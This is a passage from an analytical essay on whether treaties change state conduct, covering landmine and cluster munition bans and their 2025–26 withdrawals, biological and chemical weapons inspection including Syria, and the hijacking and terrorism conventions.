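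In the model, a pledge by one side could bring in a reluctant opponent, but the data support this only weakly. Governments that had used mines were less likely to join, as expected. Democracies, which should worry more about their reputation with voters, were no more likely to join than other governments, and they were more likely to use mines.

The study's analysis of conduct after signing covers about 20 countries between 2000 and 2009, treating each government and rebel group as a pair. The simple model compares signatories with non-signatories, controlling for earlier mine use and other conditions. The fuller model also corrects for selection, much as von Stein's did. In the table, a negative number means less mine use, but the numbers are not percentages. The range in brackets is the 95% margin of error.

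| Estimated effect | Simple model | Fuller model |
|---|---|---|
| Government joins the treaty: its own mine use | −0.65 (±0.45) | −0.55 (±0.86) |
| Rebels sign the pledge: their own mine use | 0.04 (±0.60) | −1.02 (±0.91) |
| Government joins the treaty: rebels' mine use | 0.51 (±0.27) | 0.80 (±0.67) |

Gleditsch and colleagues conclude that the treaty had no notable effect of its own on governments. Governments that had not been using mines were more likely both to join and to comply. Peace Science Digest's *Influencing Armed Nonstate Actors to Comply with Humanitarian Norms*, a summary for general readers, likewise reports that signing had no independent effect on states.

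The study doesn't show that the treaty's apparent effect on governments vanished once selection was taken into account. The estimate barely changed, from −0.65 to −0.55, and the fuller model showed practically no correlation (−0.01) between the hidden causes of a government's joining and those of its mine use. But the estimate's margin of error almost doubled, so the study can't rule out that the treaty had no effect on governments.

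The result for rebels depends much more on the correction. Geneva Call mostly approaches groups that use mines, so signatories would look worse than other groups in a simple comparison even if the pledge restrained them. The estimated link between the unmeasured causes of signing and those of mine use is strong, and the pledge's effect appears only after correcting for that link. Gleditsch and colleagues suggest that rebels may value a rare chance at international recognition or be especially exposed to monitoring. But the Sudanese movement had already stopped using mines when it signed, and Colombia's FARC rebels, who never signed, began removing mines in 2015 as part of a peace process.

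The study's measure of mine use includes improvised bombs set off by remote control, which the treaty does not ban. A rebel group that gave up mines but kept setting off roadside bombs by radio would therefore appear to have broken its pledge.

Governments used mines less as the number of treaty members grew, which is what campaigners would expect if the stigma against mines was spreading. But the total number of members rose throughout the period and was the same for every country in any given year, so anything else that made mines less attractive over those years would produce the same pattern.

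### The United States outside the treaties

American policy is the most important test of stigma, because the United States has both the means to use these weapons and close allies that have banned them. Its policy on antipersonnel mines has changed repeatedly:

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Congress halts exports |
| 1997–98 | Bill Clinton declines to sign the treaty, then sets a goal of joining by 2006 if the military finds alternatives |
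| 2004 | George W. Bush drops the goal but plans to give up mines that stay active indefinitely |
| 2014 | Barack Obama rules out production, and use outside Korea |
| 2020 | Donald Trump lifts Obama's limits |
| 2022 | Joe Biden restores them |
| 2024 | Biden sends mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Trump lifts the limits again |

The treaty was the same throughout, so it can't explain these reversals, most of which followed a change of president. The export ban also came five years before the treaty, though campaigners were already at work.

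American forces' use of landmines changed less than presidents' announced policies. In the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, they are known to have used antipersonnel mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. Stigma may have contributed, but American forces also had little need for a weapon that mainly helps defenders hold ground, because they mostly fought far from home with control of the air.

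That restraint came into question in 2026. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes the Landmine Monitor, which cites images suggesting that American aircraft may have scattered antivehicle mines in or near populated areas of Iran that March. The use remains unconfirmed, and the treaty does not cover antivehicle mines.

US policy on cluster munitions followed a similar course. In 2008 the Pentagon promised that after 2018 it would stop using types that leave more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded, but it abandoned the deadline in 2017. The United States made at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025). In August 2026 the State Department told Congress that it planned to deliver almost 50,000 more,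 according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026). Any remaining stigma did not stop Washington from supplying these weapons when a major war created demand for shells.

### The first withdrawals

No state had left either treaty until 2025, when Lithuania left the cluster munition convention. Within a year, five members had left the mine treaty. Both treaties require a departing state to give six months' notice and explain its reasons.

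| State and treaty | Notice | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania, cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, mines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland, mines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland, mines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five governments cited the threat from Russia, which borders each of them and has never joined either treaty. Lithuania had argued that it could not safely rule out a weapon Russia was using in Ukraine. At least 47 countries criticised its exit from the cluster munition convention, but it did not reconsider, and it left the mine treaty nine months later.

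Poland has moved fastest since leaving. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers and that officials have raised the possibility of exporting them to allies. Finland plans to start producing a million mines in 2028. Lithuania has begun talks with Poland and Ukraine about production, and Latvia reportedly wants to use European Union funds to buy mines, according to campaigners quoted in Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu* (2026). Human Rights Watch does not list Estonia among the states seeking mines, nor Lithuania among those with new cluster munition production.

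The mines may not help. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International told Portal Obronny that nobody had produced data during Poland's withdrawal to show that antipersonnel mines had stopped Russian troops in Ukraine. He opposes the weapon, and military planners may have evidence they do not publish. But for judging whether treaties change what states do, it is enough that the governments believed they needed mines.

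The withdrawals fit the sceptics' account well. These states had joined when a Russian attack seemed unlikely, and they left when they came to fear one. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the mine treaty. It had hosted the negotiations in 1997 and has a much shorter border to defend than Finland, so the two countries differed in both their commitment to the ban and their military needs.

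The way they left is harder for the sceptics to explain. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states did not recommend leaving until March 2025. Parliaments then debated and voted, and the governments waited out the notice period. No government is known to have laid mines while it was still bound. If treaties did not constrain governments, Poland could have ordered mines in secret or ignored the ban as soon as Russia invaded. The three-year delay is weak evidence by itself, since the military may have taken that long to decide it wanted mines. The public procedure is better evidence, because it gave opponents at home and abroad time to object and gave Russia notice of the plans.

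Destroying their stocks has also delayed these governments for longer than the notice period. Finland destroyed its mines as a member, while Poland, which signed in 1997, destroyed most of its roughly one million before it ratified in 2012. By the time Finland begins production in 2028, it will have spent more than a decade without an operational stock. The humanitarian benefit is smaller than the number of mines destroyed suggests, because Finland's mines were in storage and not injuring anyone. The treaty led Finland's army to give up its mines in peacetime, which was a real concession, but it did not stop Finland from rearming once the government thought it might have to fight.

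#### Ukraine's claimed suspension

A member that gives notice of withdrawal from the treaty during an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends. Ukraine announced its withdrawal on 29 June 2025, according to The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025). Under this rule, it would have remained bound for the rest of the war with Russia. On 18 July it said that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty instead.

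The campaign considers Ukraine's suspension of the treaty unlawful, because members promise never to use mines "under any circumstances" and the treaty has no procedure for suspension. Ukraine replies that Russia has used mines extensively since 2022. Members must obey the ban even when an enemy ignores it, so they give up the protection of reciprocity. Ukraine was the first member to face a full-scale invasion by a state that had never accepted the ban.

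Within three years, Ukraine's government went from treating reported mine use as possible misconduct by its troops to claiming a right to use mines. After reports that its forces had used mines around Izium in 2022, the government said it would investigate. By late 2024 it was accepting mines from the United States, although the treaty forbids members to acquire them. It has since made and used new mines, including 3D-printed ones that drones can drop.

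Other members did little in response to Ukraine's suspension and the five withdrawals, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines described their public reaction as relatively muted. Ukraine received 28% of international funding for mine clearance and related work in 2025, the year after the United States announced its first transfer of mines to Ukraine. Donors could hardly have cut that money without leaving Ukrainian civilians among the mines that Russia had laid.

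## What inspection adds to a weapons ban

Neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munition convention has a permanent inspectorate, so campaigners do much of the checking. That works reasonably well for weapons whose victims can be found, but badly for a weapon that a government can develop in a closed laboratory and keep in a bunker for decades.

Verification means collecting and checking evidence on whether parties comply with a treaty. Comparing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 with the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 gives a rough idea of what verification adds, because they ban similar weapons but only the chemical treaty has inspectors. Both forbid states to make or keep weapons that the 1925 Geneva Protocol had only forbidden them to use.

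### The Soviet biological weapons programme

A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, but no international body has a right to enter a suspect laboratory. The treaty's only staff work in a small support office in Geneva.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of the three governments that kept the official copies. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, nominally a civilian drug agency, which developed biological weapons alongside military laboratories. The Soviet weapons programme, which already existed when the country joined the treaty, expanded afterward to employ tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases.

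In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation but could not send anyone to look, and some American scientists found the meat story credible. The Soviet Union would have vetoed a complaint to the Security Council. Western governments understood the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed.

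The United States, by contrast, had given up its biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because officials thought they had little military use. The Soviet Union still wanted such weapons and kept them despite the treaty, so each superpower did what it already wanted to do, as sceptics about treaties would expect.

Secrecy also made it harder for states to believe that others were showing restraint. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He began to doubt this in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found no sign of cheating. Inspectors could have produced the same evidence much earlier.

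Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the treaty, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would miss a hidden programme while exposing commercial and defence secrets. This objection has some force, because a laboratory can grow a dangerous stock from a few cells, using equipment that also makes vaccines. Chemical weapons usually need larger quantities and leave more physical evidence. These differences between the weapons may partly explain why the two treaties' records differ.

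### How long a breach can stay hidden

In the earlier model of reciprocity, the victim of a breach answers in the next round. A secret programme gives the violator longer. Suppose a breach stays hidden for k periods. In each of them the violator receives T, the payoff for breaking the rule alone. After that, both sides break the rule and it receives P:

value of cheating = T(1 − δ^k) / (1 − δ) + δ^k × P / (1 − δ)

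Lasting restraint is worth R / (1 − δ). Restraint is therefore at least as good as cheating when

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

If k is 1, this is the original condition. With the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1), the right-hand side is 0.5. The table is for a government with a δ of 0.8, meaning it values the next period at 80% of the present one. The last column gives the lowest δ at which restraint would survive each delay.

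| Periods hidden (k) | 0.8^k | Does restraint hold? | Lowest δ that would hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | Yes | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.51 | Yes | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.41 | No | 0.84 |
| 14 | 0.04 | No | 0.95 |

This government can tolerate a delay of three periods but not four. If a period is a year, 14 periods is roughly the time from the Biological Weapons Convention taking effect to Pasechnik's defection. The formula probably exaggerates the danger somewhat, because a government cannot threaten anyone with a weapon it keeps secret, so a hidden stockpile may be worth less than T.

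Inspectors also do not have to catch every breach. If they have the same chance of exposing the violator in each period, whatever happened before, then 25% per period is just enough to make restraint as good as cheating with these payoffs and a δ of 0.8.

All of this holds only if somebody responds to the discovery. If nobody does, the violator keeps receiving T after being discovered, so earlier discovery makes no difference.

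### From declaration to penalty

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members. Many parties to the 1925 Protocol kept gas for retaliation. The Convention allows no reservations, so its members may not do this and have to penalize a violator in some other way.

A new member begins by declaring any chemical weapons and related facilities it has had since 1946, according to *Fundamental Provisions*, a summary by NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. The member also declares civilian plants that handle certain chemicals above set amounts, since many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary industrial uses.

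Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague then check the declaration. They belong to its Technical Secretariat, which answers to an Executive Council of 41 states and a yearly conference of all members. They routinely visit declared sites. When a state is destroying weapons, they stay at the plant throughout, watching the process on camera and reading the plant's records, according to the OPCW. But routine inspections mostly cover declared sites, so inspectors may never visit a site that a government leaves off its list.

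A member that suspects an undeclared site can ask for clarification. If the answer does not settle the matter within 60 days, it can request a special session of the conference, according to the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. It can also demand a challenge inspection, in which a team goes at short notice to any place in the suspected state's territory. That state may shield unrelated secrets but may not refuse the visit. The Executive Council can block the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours, for instance because they consider the request frivolous or abusive.

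No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. A state that did so might have to reveal its intelligence, would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing, and could expect the accused state to demand an inspection in return. The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some cheating, but how much cannot be measured.

When the evidence points to a breach, the Executive Council asks the state to correct it by a deadline. If the state does not, the conference can suspend some of its rights in the organisation. In serious cases the conference can recommend joint measures, such as sanctions, but each member decides whether to take them. The conference can refer the most serious cases to the Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force.

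Enforcement can stop at that last step. In The Hague, a two-thirds majority of those voting for or against can impose penalties, so no state has a veto, but the penalties are mild. The Security Council can impose severe penalties, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

### The declared stockpiles

Workers at a plant in Blue Grass, Kentucky, destroyed the last declared chemical weapon on 7 July 2023. The OPCW (2023) reports that its inspectors have observed the destruction of 72,304.34 metric tonnes since 1997. Eight states had declared these weapons, according to NACWC, and Russia and the United States held more than 90% of them.

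The tonnage destroyed measures compliance, but the convention probably caused only part of that destruction. Congress had ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, and the first plant began work in 1990. That year Washington and Moscow agreed to reduce their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. The agreement never took effect, but it suggests that both wanted smaller arsenals before the convention existed. The convention required them to destroy the last 5,000 tonnes as well.

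Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspection mattered most for a government that would disarm only if its rival did too, because each side could see that the other was really burning or neutralising its weapons. Both finished well after the final deadline of 2012, Russia in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Technical problems and local opposition to incinerators caused much of the American delay. Neither government could have hidden its delay from the other, and neither used the other's delay as a reason to stop.

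### Syria

Syria is a better test of how inspection affects an unwilling government. It had stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its use of gas during the civil war showed what its leaders wanted the weapons for. On 21 August 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed, by some counts, more than 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus.

The United States threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's main ally, proposed that Syria hand over its weapons instead. Syria joined the convention on 14 September, the same day that the American and Russian foreign ministers agreed on a plan to remove the weapons. Two weeks later the Security Council made the plan binding in Resolution 2118. The Council threatened further measures if Syria did not comply, but imposing them would have required another vote, which Russia could veto.

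President Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It missed deadlines for handing them over, but the last of them left Syria in June 2014. An American firm later destroyed the remnants, some 75 cylinders of hydrogen fluoride, in Texas, as The New Arab's *Syria's chemical weapon stash '100 percent destroyed'* reports. Inspectors also confirmed that all 27 production facilities Syria had declared had been destroyed.

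The threat of force clearly made Assad join the Chemical Weapons Convention, and without it Syria probably would not have given up 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. But air strikes alone could not have removed them safely, since bombing a store of nerve agent may scatter it, and pilots can't tell what remains in the rubble. The convention supplied a destruction procedure and inspectors whom both Washington and Moscow would accept, and safe removal would hardly have been possible without something like it.

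#### What the declaration left out

The OPCW began questioning Syria's declaration in 2014. Over the next decade its staff raised 26 issues and resolved seven. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the other 19 involve possibly large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

| | Declared under Assad | Found or suspected since |
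|---|---|---|
| Locations | 26 | More than 100 others |
| Production facilities | 27 | At least one more |
| Chemicals | About 1,300 tonnes | Warfare agents in buried barrels and a further nerve-agent ingredient |
| Bombs and rockets | About 1,230, unfilled | Dozens more |

Attacks continued after Syria joined. Government forces dropped chlorine, which has many lawful uses and is easy to obtain, and they used sarin again in 2017. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group, attributes 217 chemical attacks to them from 2011 onward, a figure cited by Doğru and Çuhadar (2026), in *الأمم المتحدة*. That total includes attacks from before Syria joined. International investigators have named those responsible in far fewer cases because they need samples, witnesses and records that can withstand challenges from a hostile government.

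At first, a joint team from the United Nations and the OPCW investigated who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In October 2017 it blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed extensions of the team's mandate before and after that report, and the team closed. In June 2018, OPCW members voted to set up their own team, which no single state could veto. By January 2026 it had issued five reports covering seven cases, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. It blamed the government for most of the cases and Islamic State for at least one.

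#### Suspension

The new team's first report covered three attacks on the village of Latamenah in March 2017. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used there, declare any weapons it still held, and resolve the open questions about its original declaration, but Syria did none of these things.

In April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's right to vote, along with some other privileges. Asharq Al-Awsat reports 87 votes in favour and 15 against, with 34 abstentions. Russia, China and Iran voted against. Abstentions do not count toward the two-thirds majority, so the motion passed with 85% of the votes counted. Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) notes that this was the first time the organisation had imposed such a penalty on any member.

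The penalty came four years after the attacks and was small for a government fighting for survival. Assad completed none of the required steps before he lost power. The United States also bombed Syrian targets in response to chemical attacks, alone in April 2017 and with Britain and France a year later. Those strikes hurt the government more than losing its vote did, but foreign governments decided on them outside the treaty, and Assad could not know which attack would provoke them. The first strike did not prevent the attack on Douma that led to the second.

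#### After Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities let inspectors in. They automatically inherited the same treaty duties but were more willing to carry them out. In the OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the Executive Council describes the period before his overthrow as "more than 11 years of obstruction".

Inspectors began visiting suspected sites in Syria in March 2025. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20, taken samples and interviewed former weapons experts. Syrian officials handed over dozens of boxes of documents. Analysis of buried barrels found chemical warfare agents. Late inspections can also miss evidence. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site before the OPCW could identify them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Security threats forced the inspectors out of the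 country in March 2026.

Inspectors returned that spring and in May found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals and equipment. Syria says there were more than 70 munitions and that it also recovered raw ingredients for sarin. According to Defence24, Syria amended its declaration in June to add another production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites.

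On 9 July 2026, the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights by consensus. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights* counts 67 states as sponsors of the decision. The suspension was meant to last until Syria completed all three steps demanded in 2020. Syria had not done so, but in November 2025 the conference had authorised the Council to take partial progress into account. Members were rewarding the government for its change of attitude before it had completed the steps. That was sensible if they wanted it to keep cooperating, although they gave up some leverage over the 19 unresolved issues.

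In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in Syria. None had a chemical filling, but this was the first such destruction there since 2014. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, called the progress important at a November meeting of members. *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*, from the Syrian state news agency SANA, adds that inspectors had identified more suspected weapons equipment in early November.

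Syria has also detained 18 people suspected of working on the programme, and its envoy told the Security Council that a first court hearing was being prepared. At the same meeting, Russia again questioned the findings against Assad's government, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026).

### Inspection without political will

Inspectors made Assad's chemical weapons programme harder to run, even though he obstructed them. He lost his declared factories and most of his known stock. Any sarin production afterward had to stay small enough to hide, and his forces relied heavily on chlorine, which kills fewer people. No later chemical attack in Syria killed nearly as many people as the one in Ghouta. Inspection does not fully explain the lower death tolls, because the war was also changing for other reasons, especially after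 Russia sent its air force in 2015.

The inspectors' long list of unanswered questions did little to change Assad's behavior, and inspection did not protect the people gassed while he remained in power. But the list preserved evidence against him, and it let his successors and the OPCW start from known gaps in the declaration instead of searching the whole country. Because uncooperative governments sometimes fall, inspection may be worth funding even while they are in power.

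The inspectors could not punish him, and a more powerful violator is even harder to punish. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all its declared chemical weapons. Less than six months later, attackers used Novichok, a nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union, against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Russia denies responsibility. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* of November 2026, the British government blames Russia for that attack, for the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and for using riot control agents, which the convention forbids in war, against Ukrainian troops.

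If the British account is right, Russia kept or rebuilt a capability that its declaration left out, while inspectors correctly certified the destruction of everything on the list. Britain wants the OPCW to formally identify who used the chemicals in Ukraine. Such a finding could help governments that already want to impose their own sanctions. Other members showed some willingness to act in November 2023, when Russia failed to win re-election to the Executive Council. But Russia could veto any binding sanctions in the Security Council, however quick and thorough the inspectors were.

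## Counter-terrorism conventions and the duty to extradite or prosecute

The counter-terrorism conventions have no inspectors and depend on the police, prosecutors and courts of whichever state has the suspect. That state's government may not want to punish anyone. Most of the conventions copy the hijacking convention adopted at The Hague in December 1970. *International instruments related to the prevention and suppression of international terrorism* (Hartmann, 2006) analysed twelve of them and found that they essentially share the Hague convention's structure.

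Governments wrote the Hague Convention in a hurry. In September 1970, the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine had hijacked several airliners and held more than 400 passengers and crew hostage in Jordan. The existing treaty, signed in Tokyo in 1963, dealt mainly with the safe return of aircraft and the powers of their commanders. It did not oblige any state to prosecute hijackers or extradite them.

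Under the Hague Convention, a person commits hijacking by unlawfully seizing or taking control of an aircraft in flight, using force, threats or "any other form of intimidation". Attempting or helping to do this is also an offence. A flight begins when the crew closes the outer doors and normally ends when somebody opens them. The hijacker's motive does not matter. Each party must make hijacking a crime in its own law and set severe penalties, because the convention does not itself criminalise it.

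Parties must also give their courts jurisdiction, meaning the legal power to try the case. Suppose a hijacker forces an Italian airliner to land in Greece and then escapes to Egypt. Italy has jurisdiction because the aircraft is registered there, and Greece has jurisdiction because the aircraft landed there with the hijacker on board. Egypt has no connection to the crime, but it must be able to try the hijacker if it does not extradite, so that hijackers cannot escape trial by choosing where to run.

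Egypt must then extradite the hijacker or submit the case to its own prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever", even if no state requests extradition. The prosecutors must decide whether to bring charges as they would for any serious ordinary crime. To remove one common obstacle to extradition, the convention adds hijacking to the parties' existing extradition treaties and lets states that require a treaty for extradition use the convention as one.

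### How an unwilling government avoids the duty

The duty to submit a case to prosecutors does not require a trial. Prosecutors may drop a case because the evidence is weak, or because the suspect is ill or agrees to testify against others. Hartmann thinks they may even drop charges as part of a deal to free hostages, if national law allows this for comparable crimes. To challenge such a decision, another government would have to prove bad faith, which is very difficult when the evidence and the prosecutors are in the country where the suspect has taken refuge.

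A trial can also end in a token punishment. In 1983 hijackers took an Iran Air flight with 400 people on board to Paris and surrendered. French courts sentenced them to prison, but the sentences were later suspended and France gave them asylum. France may have had good reason to protect them from Iran's government, but hijackers elsewhere could see that the hijacking had ended in asylum.

Governments have many legal grounds for refusing extradition. Some constitutions forbid handing over citizens, and most of the older conventions leave states room to refuse extradition for political offences. European human rights law forbids extradition to a country where the suspect faces a real risk of torture. A government can use these protections sincerely or as an excuse. The lawyer Alona Evans, whom Hartmann cites, reported that governments had granted only 6 of 87 extradition requests in international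 terrorism cases and had expelled 145 suspects. An expelled suspect may end up in court or in a safe haven. Extradition was rare in these cases, but we can't tell from the figures how rare it would have been without the conventions.

Prosecuting a hijacker can also be dangerous for the state that does it. In September 1970 Britain was holding Leila Khaled, a PFLP member whom passengers and crew had overpowered during a failed hijacking. The PFLP seized another airliner to obtain her release. Cabinet papers show that British officials thought releasing her would breach the Tokyo Convention, although it did not require them to try or extradite her. Britain had strong reasons to want hijackers punished, but it released her within weeks, putting the hostages' lives ahead of what it believed was a legal obligation.

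Such cases help explain why a government might prefer that other countries prosecute hijackers. Every country's travellers are safer if hijackers have no refuge, but the country that puts them on trial may become the next target. A government that quietly lets them leave avoids that danger and still benefits from trials elsewhere.

#### Reservations and the missing enforcer

Some states have also narrowed the duty. The record for the United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of Terrorist Bombings* (1997) lists 170 parties and any conditions they set on joining. Malaysia and Singapore reserve the right not to prosecute suspects they hold under preventive detention laws. Mozambique will not extradite its citizens, and Viet Nam will not use the convention as a legal basis for extradition. Some of these conditions still allow effective punishment, but they give the government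 more choice.

A state that believes another has broken the bombing convention can seek arbitration and, if that fails, go to the International Court of Justice. But 29 parties have opted out of this procedure, including the United States, China, India and Israel.

The United Nations convention against torture contains a duty to extradite or prosecute similar to the one in the counter-terrorism conventions. Senegal had sheltered Chad's former dictator, Hissène Habré, since 1990. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Senegal must prosecute him without further delay or extradite him, and a special court in Senegal convicted him in 2016. The International Court probably helped bring about the trial, but a new Senegalese president who favoured one had taken office a few months before the ruling.

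Attempts to build stronger enforcement into the aviation treaties failed. Canada and the United States proposed a convention for joint action against states that sheltered hijackers, but governments could not agree on it. In 1978 the leaders of seven industrial countries declared in Bonn that they would halt flights to and from such states. The declaration had no legal force, but it threatened a government's airline as well as its reputation. The seven countries later invoked it against Afghanistan.

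### Why there is still no comprehensive convention

Since 2000, a United Nations committee and its successor working group have tried to add a general convention on terrorism, based on a draft from India, to the existing separate ones. Negotiators settled most of the text, including another duty to extradite or prosecute, within about two years. They still disagree about whom the convention should exclude.

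Governments disagree about whether the new convention should cover armed groups fighting foreign occupation. Members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation want humanitarian law, rather than the convention, to govern the acts of all "parties" to an armed conflict, including under foreign occupation. Western governments and India prefer the term "armed forces", which would leave more of these groups covered by the convention. The best-known examples are the Palestinian territories and Kashmir. Some governments also want the convention to cover unlawful violence by a state's own forces, while others insist that existing law already deals with it.

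The same disagreement arose over the bombing convention. When Pakistan joined in 2002, it declared that the treaty did not apply to armed struggle for self-determination against foreign occupation. Australia, Austria and Canada objected that this defeated the treaty's purpose of suppressing bombings, whoever carried them out. Yet Australia and Austria accepted that the convention was still in force between themselves and Pakistan. The objections recorded the disagreement but did not force Pakistan to either withdraw its declaration or leave the treaty.

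Negotiators have sought consensus on the comprehensive convention, so a small group can block agreement. A vote could produce a text, but governments that rejected its definition could stay out or join with declarations like Pakistan's. The deadlock goes beyond drafting because governments disagree about which violence they are willing to punish, and the conventions depend on that willingness.

### Treaties and metal detectors

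Studies of the conventions usually count attacks, because governments publish little about extraditions and prosecutions. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990), in *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, tested whether transnational attacks became less frequent after particular agreements and security measures. They used the ITERATE database, which draws on press and broadcast reports. An attack counts as transnational if it involves victims, targets or institutions from more than one country.

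Their data run from 1968 to 1988, in three-month periods. The method, known as intervention analysis, compares the series before and after a known date while allowing for the tendency of busy periods to follow one another. In its simplest form:

attacks this quarter = a + b × attacks last quarter + c × D + random variation

D is 0 before the agreement and 1 afterward, so c measures the immediate change. If b is less than 1, the eventual change is c / (1 − b). With invented values of −6 for c and 0.4 for b, attacks would fall by 6 in the first quarter and eventually by 10.

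In a 1990 study, Enders and colleagues found that international agreements had no discernible effect on terrorism. Metal detectors reduced hijackings, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. According to *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006), the study tested the convention protecting diplomats, which took effect in 1977; United Nations resolutions on hijacking from 1969–70 and on hostage-taking from 1985; and the American air raid on Libya in 1986. Enders and colleagues found a fall in hijackings only when their model of the hijacking resolutions also included metal detectors.

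This is useful but limited evidence against the conventions. D switches from 0 to 1 on a single date for the whole world, although states join a convention over many years. The test could easily miss a gradual decline in attacks as members joined and changed their laws. A treaty might also lead governments to prosecute more attackers without reducing the number of attacks, and it would then have changed what states did.

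The result for metal detectors has more support. Lum and colleagues searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found only seven evaluations that were at least moderately rigorous. They pooled the estimates for airport screening:

| Type of attack | Average change per period | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hijackings | 6.3 fewer | 8.8 to 3.1 fewer |
| Other attacks | 6.8 more | 3.7 to 9.8 more |
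| All estimates together | 1.0 fewer | 2.9 fewer to 1.0 more |

The pooled figures are only illustrative, as Lum and colleagues warn. Several estimates come from the same data and researchers, and the periods and kinds of attack vary. But the pattern is easy to understand. In *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99*, Enders and Sandler (2001) describe attackers as dividing limited resources among methods, so when screening makes hijacking harder, some turn to kidnapping or bombing.

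A government can also install metal detectors at its own airports without help from the country where a hijacker wants to land. The Hague Convention is needed most where a foreign government would rather not act. Prosecution may be a weak deterrent even when it happens. William Landes's 1978 study of American hijackings, one of the seven evaluations, found no clear effect from longer prison sentences.

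### The Cuban understanding of 1973

The apparent success of metal detectors may partly reflect an agreement between the United States and Cuba. A second paper, by Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990), ranks airport screening as the most successful of four policies and dates its start to 5 January 1973. On 15 February, 41 days later, the two countries agreed to return hijackers or put them on trial. Both changes came in the same quarter, so a study that uses quarterly data cannot separate their effects.

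Cuba had been the favourite destination for people hijacking American aircraft. Attempts fell from more than two dozen in 1972 to almost none in 1973. Screening probably caused much of the drop, because it also stopped hijackers who wanted a ransom or planned to go elsewhere. The loss of Cuba as a safe landing place may have discouraged others.

The two governments had no diplomatic relations and communicated through Swiss diplomats. Cuba had not joined the Hague Convention, yet their understanding contained much the same duty and covered stolen boats as well as aircraft. Each government could make exceptions for people fleeing for strictly political reasons from a real and immediate danger of death, provided they had not hurt anyone or demanded money.

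Both governments already wanted this result. The United States wanted the hijackings to stop. Cuba had come to see many hijackers as criminals or possible spies, had been imprisoning some, and had passed its own law against hijacking in 1969. It also wanted the United States to punish people who seized Cuban boats and aircraft to reach Florida. The understanding gave each government reason to expect the other to act.

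After exiles bombed a Cuban airliner in October 1976, killing 73 people, Cuba cancelled the understanding, which lapsed the following April. But Cuba continued to imprison hijackers. In September 1980 it sent two back to the United States for trial, and a new series of hijackings to Havana soon ended. Because Cuba acted largely as before once the understanding had lapsed, its own interests explain its conduct better than the legal duty does.

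### Foreign aid as an informal penalty

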